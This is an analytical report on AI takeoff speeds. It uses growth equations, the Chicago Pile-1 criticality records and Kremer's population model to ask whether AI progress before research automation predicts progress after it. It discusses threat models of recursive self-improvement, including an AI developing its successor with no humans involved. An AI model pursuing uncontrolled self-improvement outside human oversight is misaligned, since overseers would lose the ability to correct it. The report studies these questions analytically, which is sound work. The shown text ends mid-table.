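# Whether AI progress before research automation predicts progress after it

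## The question and the terms it needs

For several years AI systems have improved along fairly smooth curves. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2019 to 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year. Human researchers and engineers did most of the work behind this progress. AI systems are now taking over some of that work and may eventually take over all of it, a change known as AI research automation. The question is whether progress before that change predicts progress after it.

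Two people can look at the same smooth curve of AI progress and make opposite forecasts about takeoff, the move from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. A gradual takeoff takes years, and weaker systems transform the economy first. A fast takeoff takes months or less, and the world changes little beforehand.

Gradualists reason from how technology usually develops. A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build and often nearly as useful, so where many groups compete, somebody builds the worse version first. Gradualists therefore expect AI that does a tenth of AI research, then AI that does half, before AI that does all of it, with each system speeding up research and making money before the next arrives. They expected the long, smooth record of progress. Nuclear weapons are the main historical exception, and gradualists would accept another if somebody showed them a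 mechanism as good as the chain reaction, but they think nobody has so far.

Defenders of fast takeoff argue that past AI progress depended on human researchers, whose brains did not improve as the systems did. Progress continued because companies hired more researchers and bought more chips. Once AI systems do the research, every improvement to them also improves the workforce that builds the next systems, and the years before automation contain very little data on a process like that. Defenders can compare this to a nuclear pile, which is quiet until it goes critical. On this view, the smooth record reflects human research and should not be extended past automation.

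Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes both the fast-takeoff and gradual-takeoff camps as expecting an accelerating loop in which AI improves AI. In the fast version, software is enough to close the loop, and vastly superhuman AI follows within months of full research automation. In the slower version, the loop also needs machines to do the physical work behind AI, so it takes years and has visible physical effects along the way. Paul Christiano, who defended the gradual view in 2018, wrote that the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence exists rather than after. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of fast takeoff, objected to Christiano's phrasing in 2021, and the two have never quite agreed on what their disagreement is.

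### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The idea of the loop goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines". He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

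Good's argument has a gap. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good tacitly relies on repetition, in which the first machine designs a second, which designs a third, and so on. But a series can improve at every step and still stay below a fixed limit. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, the next 150, the next 175, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none ever reaches 200. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms. An explosion need not follow if new ideas get harder to find, or if research has to wait for something that cleverer machines do not supply, such as chips for experiments. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) had already recast Good's claim as a question about returns, asking how much extra thinking power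 results from devoting a given amount of thinking to building better thinkers.

A feedback loop exists when a system's output later becomes an input to the same system. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Most technologies have loops of some kind, as Cunningham and colleagues remark, and AI has had them for a long time. Ord lists early cases, including a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods for training neural networks and a 2022 system that designed a faster way to multiply matrices. The claim that the loop "has not started" is therefore false if taken literally, but it is more defensible to say that the loop has so far been too weak to change the trend in AI progress.

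In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander imagines AI doing 1 per cent of the work of building the next AI, then 2, 5, 50 and finally 100 per cent. If the AI's share takes no time and the human share takes as long as before, research runs about 1 per cent faster when AI does 1 per cent of the work, which is too little to notice on a graph. It runs twice as fast at 50 per cent and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent. Defenders of fast takeoff will point to how much of the speedup comes at the very end, while gradualists will point out that the world has to pass through 50 per cent to get there.

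### How strong the loop has to be

Economists use elasticities to measure how strong a loop is. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If one per cent more fertiliser gives half a per cent more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertiliser is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If one per cent more efficient algorithms made AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and one per cent more capable AI sped up the discovery of algorithms by 1.2 per cent, one pass through the loop would have a strength of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

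The simplest model of the whole process is a single equation, which Ord takes as his starting point:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

Here A is some measure of how good the AI is, k scales the rate of improvement, and r is the elasticity of that rate with respect to A, so a 1 per cent rise in A raises the rate of improvement by about r per cent. As A rises, its percentage growth rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and rises if r is above 1. The table shows three systems that start at A = 1 with k = 0.1, so each begins by growing at 10 per cent a year.

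| Years elapsed | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

With r at ½, the system keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls. The first doubling takes 8.3 years, the next 11.7, and the one after that 16.6. With r at exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 6.9 years. With r at 2, the doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the curve goes to infinity at year 10. Ord doubts that anybody in the field believes capability would actually become infinite. Some limit that the equation leaves out will stop the real process earlier, and the serious claim is only that such a curve might fit well over a very large range of capability. The values in the row for year 1 are so close that an observer with one year of data could hardly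 tell the three cases apart.

Self-sustaining acceleration is growth of the r = 2 kind, whose rate keeps rising even though nobody adds people or chips from outside. The condition about outside inputs matters because adding inputs can also sustain growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity of new ideas to existing ones is well below 1. Those industries grew steadily by putting more and more effort into research.

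That fact gives the defender of fast takeoff a sharper argument than Good's. Ord works it through with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0, because later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones. If L is a fixed number of humans, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate of A falls over time. If AI does all the research and A is its efficiency, meaning how much work it does on a given chip, then L is the number of chips times A. L now grows along with A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. With the invented values λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 0.6 with human researchers and 1.2 after full automation, even though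 ideas are no easier to find. The same values of λ and β therefore give slowing growth with a fixed human workforce and accelerating growth with an AI workforce. Steady growth during years of increasing human effort does not indicate that this change is coming.

Even this argument, the strongest for ignoring the record, does not quite justify ignoring all of it. The exponent passes 1 only if λ is larger than β, and both parameters also affected progress when humans did the research. If their values carry over to AI researchers, which is a substantial assumption, then data from before automation are evidence about what happens after it, even though simply extending the old curve would not show it.

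Yudkowsky's December 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* made a more sweeping argument. It said that a process that is good at developing other processes, when turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for an explosion, and that progress at anything like a human pace was wildly unlikely. In terms of the equation, there is no reason to expect r to be exactly 1. In another essay, *Hard Takeoff*, he added that nobody could predict the course of such an event quantitatively, because recursion magnifies every small irregularity. A commenter asked how, if the mathematics is that hopeless, anyone can know that the moderate outcome is improbable.

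A second problem is that when r is near 1, growth stays close to what it would be at exactly 1 for a long time. At r = 1.05, each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the last, and after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, growth is only about 40 per cent faster than at the start. The value of r can also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, which could produce a temporary acceleration that ends when the less improved parts become the bottleneck. Their rough calibration puts the feedback loop below the threshold at present, but getting stronger.

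### Continuous, fast and self-sustaining

Arguments about takeoff go wrong most often because people treat three questions as one: whether progress is continuous or jumps, whether it takes months or decades, and whether it sustains itself or depends on people and chips from outside.

A smooth curve is evidence against jumps, but only weak evidence about speed. Alexander illustrates the difference with the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away, but the slope is too steep to ski. He was describing a model by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who is on the gradual side of the debate. Davidson forecast that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20 per cent of jobs, by economic value, to AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. In the table above, the r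 = 2 system never jumps before year 10, yet it goes from 10 to 100 in less than eleven months. Cotra likewise notes that a graph of AI's cognitive abilities would rise smoothly, if rapidly, throughout the takeoff she describes.

The other combinations are possible too. A single insight could take AI from well below human level to well above it overnight, without a loop. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, has grown quickly and fairly smoothly, four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but that growth would stop if companies stopped buying chips. A self-sustaining loop can also be slow if k is small.

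The term "slow takeoff" has caused confusion, partly because writers define it differently. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, records that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow takeoff" for one that takes decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano's "slow takeoff" means that world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, which would still be the most abrupt economic change in history. The LessWrong writer Raemon complains, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, that people take the word to mean they will have more time, when a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner because AI starts helping with AI research earlier. "Gradual" is only a slightly better term.

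### The trouble with "recursive self-improvement"

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but writers use the term for quite different things. A note by two of the paper's co-authors at METR, which assesses risks from frontier AI, distinguishes the main uses. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for an AI that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that in the same month, June 2026, Clark also wrote of a "prosaic" version, in which the laboratories merely become more productive at a compounding rate. Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects to all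 these uses. He says that Yudkowsky, in 2008, meant a single AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on, which is different from a company full of automated researchers training a new model.

"Recursive self-improvement has begun" is true if any feedback counts, probably false if the phrase requires acceleration, and false if it requires an AI that needs no humans. Full autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration, since progress could accelerate in a laboratory that still has plenty of human researchers, and could tail off in one that has none if r stayed below 1. Cunningham and colleagues stopped using the phrase as a technical term and write about self-sustaining acceleration instead, as this report does.

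### When evidence counts

The remaining question is how much a smooth curve should change the view of somebody who is unsure. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose someone thinks gradual and fast takeoff are equally likely, and a smooth curve up to 2026 had a probability of 90 per cent under either. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1, so the odds stay even, and more data of the same kind would not change them.

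Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the fast-takeoff view implied for the years before takeoff. Some of its defenders say it implied nothing about those years, and that gradualists should not invent predictions for them. Gradualists answer that a fast takeoff, by definition, starts from a world that weaker AI has not already transformed, which is a prediction even if nobody wrote it down. If gradualists are right, how smoothly capabilities improve matters less than how much the AI systems built along the way have already changed the economy.

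## Chicago Pile-1 before and after criticality

The nuclear pile is the usual comparison for a fast AI takeoff. The physicists who built the first one, Chicago Pile-1, measured it daily as it grew. Their records can be used to check how well the comparison fits, because they show how much of the pile's behavior after criticality could be predicted from measurements taken before it.

In a pile, a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. This fission releases energy and more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. (It is unrelated to the k in Ord's growth equation.) When k is below 1, the pile is subcritical and every chain of fissions eventually dies out. When k is exactly 1, the pile is critical and the reaction keeps itself going, and when k is above 1, the reaction grows.

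Some neutrons never cause a fission because impurities absorb them or they escape through the surface of the pile. A bigger pile has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes and k is higher. The builders could therefore raise k by adding layers.

In November 1942 Enrico Fermi's team began stacking about 40,000 graphite bricks in a rackets court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. Many of the bricks held lumps of uranium or uranium oxide, and the graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. The team slid strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile. Fermi reported in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) that any one of these strips was enough to keep the finished pile subcritical.

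### The experiment of 2 December 1942

Corbin Allardice and Edward Trapnell interviewed more than a dozen of the scientists for the account in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). The crew laid the 57th and last layer on the afternoon of 1 December. Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, who led the construction, then took measurements. They were certain the pile would go critical as soon as somebody removed the cadmium, so they locked the control rods and waited for Fermi.

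By mid-morning the next day, only one rod was still holding the reaction back, and George Weil moved it by hand from the floor of the court. At 10.37 Fermi told Weil to pull it to the 13-foot mark. The neutron counters clicked faster, and the pen recording the count began to climb. Fermi pointed to a spot on the graph and said the trace would level off there, which it did a few minutes later. Weil pulled the rod out further in steps, and each time the count rose and levelled off as Fermi had predicted. At 11.35 an automatic safety rod went into the pile because somebody had set its trip point too low, and Fermi sent everybody to lunch.

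The afternoon went the same way until 3.25, when Fermi asked for the control rod to be pulled out another foot. He told Arthur Compton, who ran the project, that this time the trace would "not level off." He calculated the rate of rise on a slide rule, waited, and calculated it again. When the rate stayed constant, he announced that the reaction was self-sustaining. At 3.53 he had Zinn put the emergency rod back in. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, so 10,000 fissions led to about 10,006 in the next generation.

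According to the usual account, the count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which makes 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give these figures in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The total is less certain in the older documents. Fermi put the doubling time at about one minute with all the cadmium out. He gave two minutes as the "relaxation time", which normally means the time to grow by a factor of 2.7, so somebody may have confused the two. A footnote in the U.S. Department of Energy account also moves the start from 3.25 p.m. to 3.36 p.m., on Anderson's authority, which would leave only 17 minutes. Depending on which figures are right, the total rise could range from about 360-fold (17 minutes, doubling every two minutes) to more than 200 million-fold (28 minutes,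 doubling every minute). The sources agree that the growth was exponential and that Fermi predicted it before Weil moved the rod.

### Delayed neutrons and prompt criticality

At k = 1.0006, the neutron count takes about 1,150 generations to double. If each generation took a thousandth of a second, the count would double in a little over a second, too fast for anyone to control the pile with a hand-operated rod. In Chicago Pile-1 it took a minute or more to double because a few of the neutrons were released late.

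Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they come out at the moment of fission. Fragments of the split atom release the rest after a delay. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*, a training handbook from 1993, sorts these fragments into six groups with half-lives from about a quarter of a second to nearly a minute. For uranium-235, the delayed neutrons make up only 0.65 per cent of the total.

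The small share of late neutrons controlled the speed of the whole reaction. If k is 1.0006 and 0.65 per cent of the neutrons are late, the prompt neutrons alone give a multiplication factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, so Chicago Pile-1 was still subcritical without the late ones. Each burst of prompt fissions died out, and new bursts started only when late neutrons arrived.

The prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves once k reaches about 1.0065, which physicists call prompt criticality. Below that point, the handbook has a formula for the doubling time:

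doubling time ≈ 0.69 × (β − ρ) / (λ × ρ)

Here β is the delayed share of the neutrons, 0.0065, and ρ is the excess of k over 1, divided by k. λ is the rate at which the fragments release their neutrons, about 0.1 per second when power is rising. For k = 1.0006 the formula gives 68 seconds, close to the one minute in Fermi's report. For k = 1.003 it gives 8 seconds. Once a reactor goes prompt critical, its power can rise by several thousand per cent in less than a second.

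Chicago Pile-1 was therefore about a tenth of the way from criticality to prompt criticality. According to the handbook, the doubling time changes smoothly on both sides of the prompt-critical point, so the neutrons do not behave dramatically differently there. Prompt criticality is dangerous because the operator no longer has time to react.

### What a subcritical pile shows

Even a pile with almost no chain reaction contains some neutrons, because uranium atoms occasionally split without being hit. These spontaneous fissions act as an outside source because they don't depend on the chain reaction, and the pile multiplies the neutrons they supply.

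In the U.S. Department of Energy handbook's example, the source adds 100 neutrons per generation and k is 0.6. The first 100 neutrons produce 60 in the next generation, then 36, then 22, and so on towards zero. Because the source adds another 100 each generation, the total rises from 100 to 160, then 196, then 218, and eventually settles at 250.

The general formula follows from asking when the total stops changing. If the source adds S neutrons per generation and the total has settled at N, then each generation consists of S new neutrons and kN neutrons from fission. So N = S + kN, which rearranges to

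N = S / (1 − k)

| k | Settled level, as a multiple of the source | Generations needed to get within 10 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 230 |
| 1 | none | – |

The observers saw this on 2 December. Each time Weil pulled the rod out further, k rose a little and the neutron count climbed to a new plateau, until at 3.25 p.m. the count kept climbing without levelling off.

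The formula also shows why the level is a poor guide to what comes next. Raising k from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the level by 2 per cent. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the level, and raising it to 1.00 removes the limit. Someone who watched only the level, without knowing that 1 − k was in the denominator, would have no reason to expect this.

### Forecasting the critical point

Physicists deal with the problem by plotting the reciprocal of the settled level. The level is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so its reciprocal is proportional to 1 − k, which shrinks steadily as k rises and reaches zero at criticality. In the handbook's worked example, an operator withdraws a control rod two inches at a time. The instruments start at 50 counts per second and show 67 at four inches and 120 at eight. Dividing the starting count by each of these gives 0.746 and 0.417. A straight line through those two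 points reaches zero at about 13 inches, the same answer the handbook gets from readings up to 12 inches. The operator can therefore estimate the critical position from readings up to eight inches, when the count has only a little more than doubled.

Fermi's team did the same thing with layers. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. A bigger pile contains more uranium and therefore a stronger neutron source, and Fermi calculated that the count at the centre would grow with the square of the pile's radius even if the material had a multiplication factor of exactly 1. To correct for this, he divided the square of the radius by the count. The result would stay constant in such a pile, but would fall towards zero as a pile approached criticality.

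The first three columns below come from Fermi's measurements. The last two are forecasts somebody could have made at each stage, using only that row and the one above it. One extends the reciprocal in a straight line, and the other assumes the count keeps growing by the same percentage per layer.

| Layers built | Count per minute | Radius² ÷ count | Forecast of the critical layer | Forecast of the count at layer 57 |
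|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – | – |
| 23 | 119 | 294 | 48 | 10,000 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 50 | 4,000 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 | 4,500 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 | 5,600 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 | 14,000 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 | 35,000 |

Fermi's own curve reached zero at about layer 56. At layer 57, with the cadmium out, the count had no settled value at all.

Between layers 23 and 45, the count grew by a steady 11 to 12 per cent per layer. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected a few thousand counts per minute at layer 57 and nothing unusual. But the reciprocal of the same counts gave a critical layer in the high forties when the pile was less than half built. Its early forecasts were up to eight layers too low, an error on the safe side, and they improved as the pile grew.

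The pile's neutron count rose about 300-fold before the pile went critical. After layer 45, the growth per layer roughly doubled, then doubled again. An observer with no theory would have had some warning from this, but only in about the last ten layers, and would not have known what was coming.

Fermi could also find k without the big pile. His colleagues had built about thirty smaller piles, none large enough to go critical. In some of them they put a neutron source at the bottom and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. From this they calculated k for an endless block of the same material, which would lose no neutrons through its surface. It came to about 1.04 for uranium oxide in the best graphite and 1.07 for uranium metal. According to Fermi, these values were probably too low by 0.003 or 0.004, and the pile went critical before the crew had finished the sphere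 they had planned. The team corrected the theory using measurements taken below the critical point.

Fermi's team could not have predicted from the settled counts alone how fast the reaction would grow after criticality, because S/(1 − k) does not include time. Two piles with different shares of delayed neutrons could have given identical counts at every layer, but after criticality the reaction might have doubled in a minute in one and in a second in the other. The team knew how fast the reaction would grow because they knew about delayed neutrons independently of the counts.

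### How Yudkowsky uses the pile

Yudkowsky told the story of the pile in his 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, including Fermi's calculation that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. In the AI version, people keep making AI more intelligent and not much happens until it is intelligent enough to set off a chain of improvements that runs much faster than the earlier work. A commenter on another Yudkowsky essay, *Recursion, Magic*, asked whether anybody could work out how much intelligence counts as a critical mass.

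Fermi could answer that question for his pile, and *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* is mostly about why that mattered. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the experiment had few ordinary precautions. The pile stood in a major city with no containment building, and Compton had avoided asking the university's president for permission. They argue that the experiment was safe because Fermi understood the pile. He knew in advance which withdrawal of the rod would start the growth, and he knew about prompt criticality, so he stopped at 1.0006. They write that AI developers are very far from understanding AI even a fraction as well.

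Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine the same pile handled by people who know only that the bricks get warmer when stacked. One character, Simplicio, says that every such process runs into a limit, so adding more bricks must be safe. Salviati replies that the limit can be far too high to save anybody. When Simplicio says that scientists cannot even agree where the dangerous point is, Salviati takes this as a reason to worry more. They also admit that Fermi could have been wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb had a theory too, but the bomb was three times as powerful as they expected because a form of lithium they had treated as inert took part in the reaction.

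This is a good argument for caution but a weaker one for expecting a fast takeoff. People who cannot tell whether k is 0.5 or 0.99 should not assume the pile will stay subcritical, but their ignorance does not make 0.99 more likely or show that a threshold exists. Physicists had a specific reason to expect a threshold, since experiments in 1939 had shown that a splitting uranium atom releases extra neutrons. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a measurement of how strongly better AI speeds up AI research.

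In the 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure a loop of this kind. He was answering people who said that chip design was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He asked how much development of the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He didn't work at Intel and couldn't answer, but Intel could have tried at least the test with 1998 computers. An AI company could run a similar test today by taking AI tools away from some of its researchers. This would measure the loop while it is still weak, as the experiments with small piles did. There can therefore be evidence about the loop before research is automated, though a graph of capabilities would not show it.

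### The pile and the bomb

This argument differs from another one about nuclear weapons, and Grace (2015) separates the two in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. The weapons argument is about a jump in the history of a technology, whereas a pile going critical is a change in a single object. Explosives had improved slowly before 1945. In 1940 nobody had made one even twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times.

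The change in a single object at criticality does not explain the historical jump in explosive power. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, but chemical ones. Nuclear reactions release far more energy, and there is nothing in between. The dates do not fit the possibility, which Grace considers, that critical mass caused the jump by ruling out small, weak nuclear weapons that might have filled the gap. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if nuclear weapons had improved gradually over that period, each year would have contained roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

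Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI to the move from chemical to nuclear energy. Anyone who expects AI to develop abruptly because the bomb did is relying on that move, which has little to do with feedback, so the analogy between AI and the pile has to rest on feedback alone.

AI also differs economically from the pile. AI systems nowhere near running their own research already do paid work, whereas nobody could have sold the heat from a subcritical pile.

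### Where the analogy fails

The bricks and the cadmium in a pile set k, and k determines whether the number of neutrons grows. At low power, the neutrons have no effect on k. During the run on 2 December, the number of neutrons rose enormously while k stayed about the same, so each doubling took about as long as the one before.

The simplest models of AI, such as Ord's equation, have only one variable, A, which both grows and sets the speed of its own growth. In the pile, neutrons multiply but don't add the bricks that would raise k. When r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last, while the doubling time in a pile with a fixed k stays constant. In this respect, the pile's growth accelerates less than the fast takeoff it is supposed to illustrate.

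The neutron count is also a poor stand-in for AI capability. With a steady source, the count in a subcritical pile stops rising, whereas AI in Ord's equation keeps improving even when r is below 1. If the source is removed, the neutrons soon disappear, but AI systems would keep what human researchers had already discovered even if the researchers all stopped working.

The comparison works better if the neutron count stands for the percentage rate at which AI improves. The outside neutron source then stands for human researchers and the companies that hire them and buy their chips. If their effort grows at a steady rate and the strength of the feedback loop, s, is below 1, AI also improves at a steady rate, which is 1/(1 − s) times the rate that outside effort alone would produce. Above 1, there is no steady rate. If outside effort alone would make algorithms 20 per cent better each year,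 a loop strength of 0.1 raises this to 22 per cent, 0.5 to 40 per cent, and 0.9 to 200 per cent.

On this version of the analogy, AI progress should speed up noticeably before the loop reaches 1, just as the neutron count in the pile rose before criticality, so gradualists can reasonably ask to see that speedup first. But the formula gives the rate only after it has settled, which takes time, especially near the threshold, so reactor operators wait after each step. AI companies will not pause after each step of automation, and one generation of the loop, from a better AI to the still better one it helps to build, may take months, so the rate may not settle before the next step.

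Suppose the growth rate has settled at 1.11 times its outside source, with a loop strength of 0.1, and the strength then jumps to 0.5. One generation later the growth rate is 1 + 0.5 × 1.11, or about 1.56 times the source. An observer who assumed the rate had settled again would estimate the loop strength at 0.36. If the strength jumped to 1.2 in the next generation, the highest growth rate the observer had seen when it passed 1 would be that 1.56. So the amount of warning depends on how quickly automation spreads compared with the generation time. The warning should be clear if automation takes twenty generations to spread, but there may be hardly any if it takes two.

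The outside source is also much harder to correct for in AI than it was in Chicago. Fermi knew how the source grew with the pile, so he could divide its effect out. AI companies have been hiring researchers and buying chips at changing rates, so anyone who sees progress speed up has to work out how much of the change came from the added researchers and chips.

Finally, loop strength may rise as AI takes over more of the research, and it may fall as the easier ideas run out. Reactors at high power have a similar complication. Fission leads to xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that operators may be unable to restart the reactor for a while after a shutdown. Engineers can calculate that effect in advance. Fermi could also extend his curve past the last measured layer, because he knew how another layer of the same bricks would change k. Nobody has a comparable theory of how the loop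 changes as AI goes from doing some of the research to doing all of it.

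## Economic growth before the industrial revolution

The world economy resembles AI more closely than the pile does, because what grows also determines how fast it grows. More people have more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people. For thousands of years, growth was too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. It sped up with the industrial revolution, and economists still disagree about whether the earlier record contained any sign that this would happen.

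Historians estimate that the world had about 170 million people in the year 1, 425 million in 1500 and 610 million in 1700. A hypothetical forecaster in 1700 has these figures and wants to predict the population in 1800, 1900 and 2000.

### Two forecasts from 1700

The simplest method is to extend the latest growth rate. Population grew by about 0.18 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700, and at that rate it would pass a billion shortly before 2000.

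A more careful forecaster would notice that the growth rate had also risen, from only about 0.06 per cent a year between the years 1 and 1500. Population was smaller then too, so perhaps the growth rate is proportional to population. To match the record from 1500 to 1700, each billion people would have to add about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date, in this case 2159.

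The table compares the two forecasts with what happened. The actual figures up to 1950 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), and the figure for 2000 comes from *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020).

| Year | Actual population (millions) | Constant growth rate | Growth rate proportional to population |
|---|---|---|---|
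| 1800 | 900 | 731 | 780 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 876 | 1,080 |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 958 | 1,338 |
| 2000 | 6,077 | 1,049 | 1,758 |

The second forecaster was right that growth would speed up but badly underestimated how much. The errors are much larger for economic output. Roodman puts world output at $397 billion in 1700 and $36.8 trillion in 2000, both in 1990 dollars. The same two methods, applied to his output figures for 1500 and 1700, give $0.7 trillion and $1.2 trillion for 2000. Using more history makes the population forecasts worse. When the methods are fitted to the whole period from the year 1 to 1700, their forecasts for 2000 drop to 0.76 and 1.12 billion people.

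When the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, 1 divided by the population falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when the population would become infinite. Fermi's team plotted reciprocals in the same way to find the layer at which their reactor would go critical. A forecaster who drew the line through different pairs of Kremer's figures would get the following dates.

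| Line drawn through | Date at which it reaches zero | Growth per billion people (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1500 | 2499 | 0.24 |
| 1500 and 1700 | 2159 | 0.36 |
| 1700 and 1800 | 2010 | 0.53 |
| 1800 and 1900 | 2024 | 0.50 |
| 1900 and 1960 | 2030 | 0.47 |

The method works well from 1800 on. A forecast based only on eighteenth-century data would have put world population in 1900 at 1.72 billion, close to the actual 1.63 billion. Before 1800, the dates the method gives are wrong by centuries. Early readings could locate the pile's critical point because the bricks stayed the same from layer to layer. In the world economy, either the strength of the feedback loop changed at some point before 1800 or the early figures are wrong.

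### Kremer's model

Kremer's explanation of why growth might be proportional to population has two parts. The first is that more people produce more ideas, which everyone can use. Inventing a plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people will use it or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

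The second part comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so each extra person adds less output than the one before. When incomes rise above a certain level, population grows until they fall back to it. Better technology therefore ends up as more people and not as richer people. Together the two parts give

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

where p is population, g is the inventiveness of each person, and α is the elasticity of output to labour. If α is two-thirds, 1 per cent better technology supports about 3 per cent more people. In Ord's equation this is growth with r = 2.

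The simple version of Kremer's model assumes that ideas get no harder to find. Following work by Charles Jones, Kremer relaxes this assumption and estimates the elasticities from modern growth rates and the long historical pattern. He estimates the elasticity of new ideas to existing technology at 0.4, well below 1, so a fixed number of inventors would make slower and slower progress. Growth accelerated anyway because better technology kept increasing the number of inventors. Ord's argument about full automation has the same structure, except that doubling the number of people more than doubles research on Kremer's estimates but at most doubles it in Ord's version.

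Growth after the Second World War is evidence against the idea that technology could have accelerated by itself, without population growth. Kremer calculates that the elasticity of new ideas to existing technology would then have to be about 4, so every doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the war, but its growth rate rose nowhere near eightfold.

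### Kremer's evidence

Kremer finds that, from one million BC to 1990, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year. Growth was fastest in the industrial era, but it had been speeding up since long before. It averaged less than 0.001 per cent a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600.

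A forecaster in 1700 could have found this pattern, though not easily. When Kremer gives long periods more weight, the link between population and growth is statistically significant at every date after 4000 BC. Without the weights, it loses significance after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and again between 1600 and 1650. The figures show no growth in that half century, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty fell.

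Kremer's second test compares regions with no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC, cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have had better technology, and therefore denser populations, by 1492. The last column shows the densities Kremer's simple model gives if every region starts at 0.031 people per square kilometre and the model is set to match the Old World.

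| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
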